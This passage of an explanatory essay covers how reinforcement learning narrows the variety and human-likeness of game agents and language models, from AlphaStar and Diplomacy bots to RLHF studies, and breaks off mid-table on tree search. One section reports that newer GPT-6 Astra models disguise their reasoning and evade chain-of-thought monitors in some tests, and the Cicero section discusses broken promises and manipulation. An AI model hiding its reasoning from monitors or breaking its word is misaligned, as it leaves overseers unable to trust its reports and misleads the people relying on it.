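In a competitive game, an agent that loses variety can become easier to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s averages s − r against an opponent who always plays paper, p − s against one who always plays rock, and r − p against one who always plays scissors. These averages add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all three are zero, which happens only when the agent plays each move a third of the time. The best policy therefore has to be mixed. An agent that plays rock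 half the time and the other moves a quarter each loses an average of 0.25 per game to an opponent who notices and always plays paper.

A reward model scores each answer separately, so the thousandth copy of a good answer gets the same score as the first. Human raters have the same limitation, since they compare a few answers to one prompt and never see the answers other users get. Each user may be satisfied, and the sameness becomes visible only when someone compares many answers.

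Games penalize predictable play only under certain conditions. Go players see the whole board, so a policy can play the same good move every time a position arises without being exploited, and AlphaGo's RL policy concentrated on fewer moves. Opponents also have to adapt. Against a frozen opponent who plays rock slightly too often, the best reply is paper every time. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's RL as computing a best response to a mixture of opponents, and a single strategy can be a best response to any fixed mixture. They therefore used human games to keep the agent's strategies varied.

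### AlphaStar's strategy statistics

Vinyals and colleagues summarized the strategy in each human replay and called this summary z. It recorded the build order (the first 20 units and buildings in sequence) and which units, buildings, effects and upgrades the player had at some point in the game. The network already received z during imitation training, but the researchers blanked it out in 10% of cases, which taught the network to play without it too.

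During RL, the bonus for following a randomly drawn z had two parts. The part for the build order depended on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's order into the human's. The part for the rest of the summary depended on Hamming distance, the number of entries that differed between the agent's summary and the human's. Each type of reward was active only 25% of the time and had its own value function. In some games the agent received no z and chose its own strategy.

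The design works against narrowing because no single strategy matches every z. An agent that always rushed its opponent would lose the bonus whenever z described a slow economic opening. The random draw from human games determines which strategies the agent practices, and RL improves how well it carries them out.

There is good evidence that z controlled the agent's strategy. The researchers fixed z to hand-picked plans, such as early flying units, and so trained 17 opponents that each followed a particular strategy.

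The evidence that variety survived in the final agent is thinner. Vinyals and colleagues report that the imitation-trained agent varied its play from one game to the next. They plot the units each agent built side by side but don't report entropy or a similar measure for either. In the league, the exploiters quickly tried new combinations of units, while the main agents did not.

Wins and losses in the league also suggest that much of the variety belonged to the exploiters. The researchers counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included at least one exploiter, and about 200 included only main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain that gap. Newer main agents simply beat older ones, as expected from steady improvement, which doesn't require an agent to play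 in many ways.

On the public ladder, AlphaStar played without a z, so how varied its play was against human opponents depended on its own choices. The researchers stopped the midpoint test after the agent was no longer anonymous, and nobody measured whether an opponent who studied the agent could have predicted its play.

The main testimony on human style comes from Dario Wünsch, the professional player and co-author. He said that AlphaStar was better than people in some respects and worse in others, and that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once, which felt human to him. He attributed this to the camera, so part of AlphaStar's human style came from limits on its interface rather than from what it had learned.

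### Lost cooperation in Diplomacy

Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet on a collection of 156,468 human games, then continued with about 20,000 updates of self-play in which one network controlled all seven powers. Half of the reward came from gaining and losing supply centers, and half from the final result. The training they describe has no KL penalty.

To measure cooperation, the researchers counted how many support orders helped another power, and how many of those were effective, meaning that the supported attack or defense would otherwise have failed. They ran 1,000 games with each agent in every seat. The last column is the product of the other two.

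| Players | Supports given to another power | Share of those that were effective | Effective help, as a share of all supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| People, public messages | 11.8% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| DipNet after imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.75% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.48% |

After self-play, the agents supported one another more often, but each support was about half as likely to make a difference, so effective support fell by roughly a third. The frequency of support alone is a poor measure of cooperation. A version of DipNet that couldn't see the board gave 12.1% of its supports to other powers, but only 0.62% of those were effective.

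Self-play did little to make the agent stronger. In a mixed tournament, the agent was rated 28.1 after imitation and 27.4 after self-play. One self-play agent among six imitators won 14.0% of its games, while one imitator among six self-play agents won 6.2%, so self-play may have taught the agent to take advantage of its more cooperative neighbors. Paquette and colleagues point out that simple RL methods also fail to learn cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray.

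The figures show a loss of cooperation more clearly than a loss of human style. People playing without messages had an effective share of 7.7%, and DipNet was about 2.5 points above that before self-play and 2.4 points below it afterwards. DipNet may have started too high because two-thirds of the games in the collection allowed private messages. Ineffective supports are also not always wasted, since people use them to propose alliances.

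Accuracy in predicting human moves is more direct evidence about style, and the self-taught agents DORA in Diplomacy and AlphaGo Zero in Go were both less accurate than agents that had learned from human games. This did not hurt AlphaGo Zero, because a Go player has no partner who needs to understand its moves, but Diplomacy agents and language models do have partners who need to understand them.

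### Variety after RLHF

For their main test, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first on human-written summaries and then by RLHF with λ = 0.05. After RL, the model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than before in their word sequences and in their content, as measured by embeddings. A measure based on whether the summaries contradicted or implied one another showed no meaningful difference.

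Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though only slightly. Kirk and colleagues believe this is the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different prompts more similar. They found the same trends in several sizes of another model family.

They also tested best-of-16 selection, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 samples from the SFT model. Across different posts, the selected summaries were as varied as the SFT model's or more so on the first two measures. Using a reward model therefore can't by itself explain the drop, and the RL training must have contributed. GPT-4, used as a judge, also rated best-of-16 above RLHF on summaries, but the method has to generate 16 summaries for each one it returns.

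Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety when they tested models that follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures are at fault, because these work best on answers of about a sentence. They also note that RLHF models write longer answers, which confounds the comparison. Their evidence for lost variety therefore comes from the summarization tests.

Raising the penalty weight λ lowered quality, as expected, but it also reduced variety among answers to the same prompt. Yet according to the formula for the best policy, a large enough λ should return the model to the SFT model, with its variety intact. The drop in variety presumably reflects how training moves toward that target, but nobody has explained it fully.

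Despite losing variety, RLHF models kept more of their quality than SFT models did on the least familiar test, which used instructions with several linked steps. Kirk and colleagues suggest RLHF for chatbots, which meet many unfamiliar requests, and SFT for uses such as story writing, where variety matters more.

### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations, had more than 70 models answer 100 of them 50 times each, and compared embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. Answers to unrelated questions have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for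 word. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated questions are too weak a baseline, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. They therefore picked out pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Jiang and colleagues, in a cautiously worded version of their paper, also say that the unrelated pairs are only a reference for the scale.

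Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, followed by a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The effective number of images was 6.2, but a few models that offered several metaphors per answer raised that figure considerably. Among answers with only one metaphor, it was 1.9. The critics dispute that the answers form two clusters, but their own data show one dominant answer. "Time" was also among the least varied of their 12 topics, so it is an unrepresentative example.

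Neither team collected answers from people, who may also choose the river metaphor. Without that comparison, the studies show that models often agree, but not that they agree more than people would. Jiang's study also compares models with one another, not each model before and after RL. The similarity could therefore come from training on the same web text or on text written by other models, as Jiang and colleagues note. Kirk's smaller experiment is better evidence of the effect of RL itself.

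Jiang and colleagues collected judgments from 25 people on each example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where tastes differed. This shows how training on preferences could narrow a model's answers, because a single score can't represent reasonable disagreement and RL then pushes the model toward one side.

### Attempts to keep variety

Developers can change how a model samples its answers without retraining it. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards words that are much less likely than the top candidate and so allows more randomness among the rest. Near-identical answers became rarer, but 61.2% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The researchers concluded that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p probably doesn't increase variety at all, so its failure is weak evidence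 about other methods. In their tests, changing the prompt reliably increased variety, as measured by embeddings.

Prompting can restore variety only to the extent that the model still responds to it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* treats the narrowing of a model's default answers and the reduced ability to steer it through its context as separate losses. A model that defaults to one metaphor but can produce 20 others on request has lost much less than a model that can't produce them.

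Other researchers change the training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) adds variety to the RL reward, which discourages repetition as an opponent does in rock-paper-scissors. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes "mode-conditioned" RL, which tells the model what kind of answer to produce. This resembles AlphaStar's z, except that the AlphaStar team could draw strategies from recorded games and measure how closely the agent followed them. Chen and colleagues cite a paper on RLVR whose title calls the choice of divergence "a neglected key" to the problem, which is consistent with the weakness of the usual penalty.

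How much reward a model loses by varying its answers depends on how good the alternatives are. If the best answer scores 1 and four others score 0.9, a model that chooses evenly among all five loses 0.08 on average. If all five are equally good, it loses nothing. In AlphaStar, following varied human strategies eventually made the agent stronger, because it got a wider range of practice. A chatbot trained with a reward model that judges one answer at a time gets no such benefit from variety.

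### Drift in reasoning text

RLVR checks the final answer and usually ignores the text in which the model works it out. Only the starting weights, and a KL penalty if the recipe has one, keep that text readable. R1-Zero was an early example of the problem, as it mixed languages in its output. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward based on the share of words in the right language. It reported that this slightly lowered performance, but kept the reward because people found the output easier to read.

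Reasoning that mixes two languages is inconvenient, but a reader who knows both can still follow it. The more serious worry is that reasoning text could stop revealing what a model is doing. In chain-of-thought monitoring, developers have a person or another model read the reasoning for signs of deception, cheating or sabotage.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a model card that reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, and significantly lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). The company also said that Astra is more likely to disguise its reasoning on purpose, according to Bensinger (2026) in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*.

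OpenAI's own evidence limits what we can conclude from this. OpenAI says in its safety overview that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they mostly show an ability to do so on instruction rather than a habit. It also says that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary, unrelated text. Astra couldn't consistently disguise its methods on harder problems, and overall it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model that hides its reasoning well would be harder to catch in them.

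It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from RL. Inc. Russia, summarizing an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, reports that newer models can solve difficult problems without writing out detailed steps. It attributes this to greater capability, architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. In some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at evading monitors.

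Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before it writes a word. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. If the reports are right, part of the decline comes from computation that no longer appears in the text. A KL penalty could keep the remaining text close to human writing and still leave a monitor with little to read. To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparison like Kirk's, of the same architecture before and after RL.

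The decline has continued in at least some tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in some tests, while the two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations.

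## Planning held close to human play, from piKL to Cicero

Self-play made DipNet's support orders less useful to its neighbors because the reward did little to keep it playing as people do. Over the next three years, researchers at DeepMind and Meta tried to make Diplomacy agents stronger while keeping their play close to that of humans. Meta's researchers used the KL penalty both in training and in the planning an agent does during a game. By 2022 they were using the same planner to decide what an agent should say to people.

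A Diplomacy agent needs people to understand it because all units are equally strong and nobody gets far alone. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) give an example in which France and Germany each order an army into Burgundy, from Paris and Munich, and neither gets in. If a French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. Germany can then keep France out only if Italy attacks Marseilles, which cancels the support. In the no-press game Germany can't ask for help in words, so Italy has to work out from earlier moves what Germany is likely to do.

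Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the attempt to improve an imitation-trained policy with ordinary RL, this time using a better network, but it failed again. They then built an agent that, in each position, sampled some candidate actions (an action is a full set of orders for one player's units), estimated how well each would do against sampled moves by the other six players, and picked the best. They trained a network to imitate these picks, then repeated the cycle. In one version, the sampled opponents came from all earlier stages of training, as in fictitious self-play. The resulting agents clearly beat DipNet, but Bakhtin and colleagues report that these agents were weaker than ones that also search during the game.

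The strongest of those search agents at the time was Meta's SearchBot, which used a human policy to suggest candidate actions but chose among them purely by expected score. Once both were on the list, an action that people play half the time counted the same as one they play once in a thousand games.

### How piKL-hedge plans a turn

Jacob and colleagues changed that choice with an algorithm called piKL-hedge, for "policy-regularized hedge". Hedge is a standard method for finding an equilibrium, in which simulated players adjust to one another over many rounds. The new algorithm adds a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy, which the Diplomacy papers call the anchor policy. It plans each turn in four steps:

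1. For each of the seven players, it samples up to 30 of the most likely actions from a policy trained to imitate human games.
2. A value network, also trained on human games, estimates every player's final score after a given combination of actions.
3. Over many iterations, each simulated player draws an action from its current policy. The algorithm then credits each of a player's candidates with the value it would have had against the actions the others drew, and updates the player's policy.
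4. The agent averages its policy over all the iterations and plays from the average.

The update in the third step is

$$\pi_i^t(a)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{CV}_i^{t-1}(a)+t\lambda\eta\,\log\tau_i(a)}{1+t\lambda\eta}\right\}$$

where CV is the total value that action *a* has built up for player *i* so far, τ is the reference policy, λ is the penalty strength and η is a learning rate. With λ = 0, this is ordinary hedge, which favors whatever has accumulated the most value.

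Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by ηt turns the total value into an average value Q(a), and the denominator into λ plus a term that shrinks to zero over the iterations. In the limit, the policy is proportional to τ(a)·e^(Q(a)/λ), which is the best policy under a KL penalty, as in RLHF, with Q in place of the reward. Q shifts as the other six players' policies change.

In the example of the two allies, who each score 1 if they attack the same province, hedge without the penalty settles on north or south by chance. The penalty favors the province people usually choose. If people attack the south 90% of the time and each ally expects the other to play like a human, the south is worth 0.9 and the north 0.1. With λ = 0.2, weighting each move by its human probability times e^(value/λ) gives 0.9·e^4.5 for the south and 0.1·e^0.5 for the north, or a 99.8% chance of going south. Further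 rounds settle at about 99.9%, so the allies coordinate better than people do while following the human convention.

With a weaker penalty, λ = 0.1, the wrong convention of both allies attacking the north is also stable, because an ally who expects the other to go north loses more by going south than it gains from the smaller penalty. The allies avoid this convention only because the search begins near human play.

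Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on how far the averaged policy can be from the human one after T iterations:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi_i^T\,\|\,\tau_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{R_i^T}{T}+D_i\right)$$

D is an upper bound on the reward. R is the regret, meaning how much more penalized reward the player could have collected with the best single policy in hindsight, and R/T goes to zero with a suitable learning rate. The limit holds because copying the human policy incurs no penalty. If a policy does at least as well as copying, its penalty can't exceed the reward it gains over copying, which is at most D.

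The guarantee is loose in practice. If the reward is a share of the final score between 0 and 1, λ = 0.1 allows a divergence of up to 10 nats on a single turn, and λ = 0.001 allows 1,000, which rules out almost nothing. Experiments are needed to determine how human the agent's play remains at such settings.

### Strength and human-likeness together

Jacob and colleagues measured how well each agent predicted human orders in 226 games and how well it scored in 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. A mild penalty therefore improved play, even though it kept the planner from simply maximizing its estimated score.

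This is probably because Diplomacy rewards good predictions of other players. A search without a penalty models all seven players as calculating the way it does, so its plans can depend on a support order that no human would think to give.

The improvement in strength over ordinary search was small, however. Jacob and colleagues also drew the seven players in each game at random from a pool of eight agents. The piKL agent, with λ = 0.001, averaged 32.9% of the points, and the same networks with unpenalized search averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be noise. The imitation policy without search averaged only 7.9%, so nearly all of the strength came from search, and the penalty mainly kept play human-like without weakening it. In Diplomacy, piKL didn't predict human moves more accurately than pure imitation, although a similar method the team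 applied to chess and Go did.

### Different penalties for oneself and for others

If every player has the same λ, a high value gives realistic predictions of people but makes the agent copy their mistakes, while a low value makes the agent strong but leads it to expect the same strength from everyone else. In DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"), Bakhtin and colleagues separated predicting players from choosing the agent's move. In each iteration of planning, every player draws its λ at random, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The agent uses 0.0001 when it chooses its actual move.

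Drawing λ at random amounts to assuming that there are several types of player. Suppose people choose two actions equally often, and one is worth 0.01 more of the final score. A player with λ = 0.1 still picks the worse action 48% of the time and one with λ = 0.01 picks it 27% of the time, while the other two types almost never do. Averaging over the four types, the planner gives the worse action a probability of about 19%.

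A single λ of about 0.007 would give the same 19%, but the two models give different probabilities for larger mistakes. If the worse action's value is 0.05 lower instead, the mixture gives it a probability of about 10%, and the single λ gives it only 0.06%. People do sometimes blunder badly, and planning as if they never do misses chances to take advantage.

On its first turn, the agent drew larger values of λ for the other players than it did on later turns and used 0.01 for itself, because Bakhtin and colleagues wanted openings as varied as people's.

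An agent could instead assume that all other players follow the imitation policy exactly, and train to beat them. Bakhtin and colleagues built such an agent, BRBot, for comparison. They argue that it overfits to the imitation policy's habits and overestimates how often people make bad moves.

### Self-play with the penalty, and self-play that only starts from people

The value network in piKL-hedge was trained on human games, so it predicted only how games between people tend to end. Bakhtin and colleagues improved it through self-play, following DORA's training procedure but replacing its search method with DiL-piKL and keeping the human reference policy fixed. The agent, Diplodocus, had two versions. Diplodocus-Low trained with player types at λ = 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with types at 0.01 and 0.1.

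This training also corrected a bias in the value estimates. Some defensive positions in Diplomacy can be held indefinitely if the defenders play accurately. A value network whose estimates reflect the clone's blunders will score such a position as nearly lost. The players in penalized self-play are human-like but make fewer blunders, so the network learns to score the position as defensible.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared several agents with the same network architecture. Each agent played against opponents drawn at random from a pool of other agents, and an equal share was again about 14.3%.

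| Agent | Role of the human policy in self-play | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting weights only | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting weights, and suggesting candidate actions throughout | 20% |
| BRBot | Playing all the opponents | 18% |
| Diplodocus-High | Reference policy for the penalty | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Reference policy for the penalty | 29% |

Starting self-play from human data without a penalty barely helped. DNVI, like DORA, became less accurate at predicting human moves as training went on, whereas Diplodocus-High stayed accurate while its score rose. The pool favors Diplodocus because five of its eight agents used DiL-piKL, so games with people are a better test.

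### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, for the tournament in which DORA came 32nd. The tournament had 200 no-press games, 50 for each of four agents. Players knew that one opponent was an AI but not which one. The organizers paid them by the hour rather than by results to discourage teaming up.

Diplodocus-High finished first by Elo rating, with an average score of 27%. A human who played 13 games came second, and Diplodocus-Low came third with 26%. BRBot came sixth with 23%. Each agent's score had a standard error of 4 points, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 games too early. The tournament still supports the claim that Diplodocus played at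 the level of experts in that group.

Three expert players then reviewed games by each agent without knowing which agent was playing. All of them named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like one and the one they would most like to have as an ally. Otherwise they mostly disagreed. One called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional while another called it very weak, and two gave opposite judgments of how well Diplodocus-High cooperated. Each expert saw only seven games per agent, and different games from the other experts, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the games.

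The experts' comments on BRBot show the mistakes an agent can make when it predicts how people move but not how they will interpret its moves. BRBot signaled friendship to every neighbor at once, which one expert considered no better than signaling it to none, and it sometimes gave support that invited other players to take its territory.

### Cicero's plans and its language

In the full game of Diplomacy, every pair of players can talk privately before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta agent that negotiates in English. A piKL planner determines what Cicero's messages should be about, and a language model writes them.

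The language model had 2.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on Internet text. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it further on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. It learned to predict the next message from the conversation so far, the state of the board, the sender's skill rating and an *intent*, a set of planned actions for the sender and the recipient. During play, the researchers always set the skill rating to the top level.

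Recorded games don't include the players' intents, so the researchers had to infer them. They trained another model to predict players' actions from their conversations. Players' actions may not match their messages when they lie, so the researchers tried to remove dishonest turns from the training data. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), a language model estimated, for each turn, how likely someone would be to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The researchers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest estimates. They also inserted lines in which both players confirmed their orders, so that the model would treat the message as a settled agreement. On a small test set, the inferred intents contained the orders mentioned in a message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for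 a simpler method.

During a game, the planner supplies the intents. Cicero's own intent is the action it currently plans to play. For the recipient, it picks the action that is best for Cicero among those that people might plausibly propose and that the planner predicts the recipient is fairly likely to play. If the intents are for Cicero to move into Bulgaria and its neighbor to support the move, the dialogue model might write a message requesting that support.

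Expert players judged the messages in 126 situations, before any filtering:

| Dialogue model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the state of the board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With the board and intents | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The conversation also affects planning, because the reference policy for each pair of players depends on what they have said to each other. A promise therefore changes which actions the planner treats as likely. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero withdraws its fleet, predicting that England will retreat 85% of the time. If England answers with hostility, Cicero keeps its defenses in place, predicting an attack about 90% of the time. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero abandon Kiel and Holland, Cicero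 moves its fleet back but leaves its armies on the coast.

During play, Cicero uses no separate lie detector and judges a promise by how often people follow through after similar conversations and whether the other player would gain from breaking it.

### Reinforcement learning and the language model

Cicero's language model learned only by predicting human messages, while self-play RL trained the networks that the planner uses to value positions and propose actions. The self-play contained no conversation because, as Bakhtin and colleagues explain, simulating the dialogue would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. They also cite earlier experiments in which agents that negotiated through self-play did well at the task but developed language nobody could interpret.

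When two Diplomacy players agree on an attack, they coordinate their orders, so the recorded games contain the results of their conversation. A reference policy for all seven players' orders together, rather than for each player separately, captures this coordination. Self-play that stayed close to this joint policy kept much of the coordination without simulating conversation.

Cicero's messages could therefore support a strategy that no human had shown it, while their wording stayed close to that of human players. However, the language model had no training signal for whether a message worked, so it learned what people tend to write when they plan certain moves, but not which wording persuades.

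The researchers made up for some of the language model's mistakes by discarding bad messages. To catch nonsense, they trained sixteen classifiers to tell real messages from deliberately corrupted ones. The classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in 362 examples labeled by experts. Brown and colleagues report that the classifiers rejected 53% of the messages generated during the tournament games. Another filter removed messages that didn't fit the intent. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' behavior and rejected those likely to hurt Cicero, such as a message telling a neighbor that Cicero planned to attack it. Experts preferred the messages this filter accepted to those it rejected 62% of the time.

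### Cicero's results against people

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. This comparison overstates its lead, because the seven players in a game split a fixed total and Cicero's high score lowered its opponents' average. The average across all seven players is 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

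The players didn't know that an AI was in their games. Brown and colleagues justify this by noting that in earlier no-press games, some players had tried to find the agent to attack it. One opponent wondered after a game whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but nobody exposed it. Bakhtin and colleagues think its odd messages went unnoticed partly because negotiation lasted only five minutes per turn and people make mistakes too.

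These games don't show how much good talking and good planning each contributed. Diplodocus had averaged 27% against people in games without conversation, but its opponents and rules were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

### How much the talking contributed

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the effect of Cicero's communication from that of its planning. They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could communicate and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, only the parts of messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained 0.2 supply centers over random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centers. Copies of Cicero already plan alike, so they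 may need conversation less than people do.

They then ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero and told the players that some opponents were AI. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them, but Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games on average if it had only matched the people in strength. Supply centers are better evidence. Cicero finished with more of them on average than people did from each of the seven starting positions.

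Before each turn's negotiation, the players entered their planned orders. A message counted as persuasive if the recipient then followed its suggestion and hadn't already planned to.

| Sender and recipient | Share of persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and hasn't mastered communication. The evidence for the gap in persuasion is fairly good, since their automatic detector was correct in 81% of the cases it flagged. The cause is less clear. Players got better at spotting Cicero as each game went on, so some may have ignored its suggestions because they came from a machine. The original league games avoided that problem but didn't measure persuasion.

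### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it spoke with. They argue that each message reflects the action Cicero intends at the time, and that it learned to link messages to actions from turns that looked truthful. They concede that it sometimes contradicted its own plans.

Cicero can break a promise that was honest when it was written, because it recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message and plays the latest plan at the end of the turn. It could sincerely promise to support France, then attack France after a conversation with Germany. The filter against harmful messages may then keep it from telling France about the change.

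The planner does include some pressure to keep promises. Cicero chooses the action that maximizes

$$u_i(a,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\log\tau_i(a),\qquad \lambda=0.003$$

where u is the expected score given its predictions of the others, and τ is what people would probably do after the same conversation. Suppose people would keep a certain promise 90% of the time and make a particular betrayal 1% of the time. The penalty for betraying is 0.003 × log 90, or about 0.0135. If u is a share of the total score, Cicero breaks its word whenever that gains it more than 1.35 percentage points. The formula contains nothing for a lasting loss of trust, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't model how its messages would affect relationships over the rest of the game.

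Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people broke commitments more often than Cicero did. Their automatic detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.5% of people's messages to one another, and 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero. These figures are rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were real, and the detector missed promises about alliances that didn't mention specific moves.

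The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, against 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor judges, correctly spotting only five lies in 2,276 messages between people, and they may have been suspicious of a machine. They also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. By the paper's counts, they marked about 5% of their own messages to Cicero as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), against 2% of their messages to people (45 of about 2,280).

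Cicero therefore seems to have lied less than its opponents in the narrow sense of announcing one move and making another. The measure doesn't cover withheld information or misleading suggestions. Brown and colleagues treat manipulation as a real risk of the technique, since controlling messages to serve a plan, as Cicero does in a board game, could also help someone defraud people.

### Hanabi and driving

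The approach also works in Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints, so a hint is useful only if the partner reads it as intended. Jacob and colleagues modified an existing Hanabi search method to penalize departures from a human policy. The resulting agent predicted human moves at least as well as imitation did and scored much higher. Hanabi is a cleaner test of the idea than Diplomacy because an agent can't make up for being misunderstood by outmaneuvering its partner.

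Jacob and colleagues also give the example of a self-driving car, which has to follow the human convention about who goes first at a four-way stop, even if self-play converges on a different rule. Diplodocus's wide gap between the two penalties would be harder to justify in driving. Its low λ for its own moves was acceptable because a surprising move in Diplomacy can be an advantage, whereas other drivers need to predict what the car will do.

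### What RLHF has in common with this work

RLHF applies the same KL penalty during training, while piKL applies it during play. A piKL agent uses the human policy on every turn, so its designers can change λ without retraining. A language model trained by RLHF normally answers without the reference model, so the penalty affects its answers only through its weights.

RLHF also lacks a model of the other party that is separate from the agent's own policy. The reference model constrains what the language model writes but doesn't predict what the user will do next. The reward model comes closest to modeling another person, but it predicts how a judge will rate a finished answer, not how a user will reply. In InstructGPT's training, the episode ended after one response, so there was no reply to predict. Lowering λ in RLHF therefore only loosens the constraint on the model's own behavior, whereas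 Diplodocus could play with a very low λ while still predicting human behavior from the other players.

When a language model is trained on longer conversations, the obvious way to write the user's side is with a model that imitates users. But an agent trained only against an imitator learns to exploit the imitator's habits, as BRBot did. The teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues exploited its simulated student in much the same way when it learned to stay silent. DiL-piKL's remedy, applied to language models, would be a simulated user that sometimes behaves like a typical imitator and sometimes acts in its own interest, for example by ending a lesson in which the teacher says nothing.

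## Human-trained policies as guides for search and for text generation

The piKL planner scores a list of candidate actions and subtracts a penalty for departing from human play. AlphaGo's Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses a human-trained policy more loosely, to guide which moves it examines first. The two calculations are closely related, and several text-generation methods work on the same principle.

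### How a policy guides tree search

MCTS builds a tree of positions from the current one. In each simulation, the program moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It runs the policy network there once and stores the probability of each legal move, called the move's prior. It then estimates who is winning and adds that estimate to the running average of every move on the path. On the way down, it always takes the move with the highest

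$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

where Q is the move's average result so far, P its prior, N the number of times the program has tried it, and c a constant that sets the weight of the prior. The second term favors moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected.

Suppose c = 1 and a position has three moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Results run from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), and an untried move has Q = 0.

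| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
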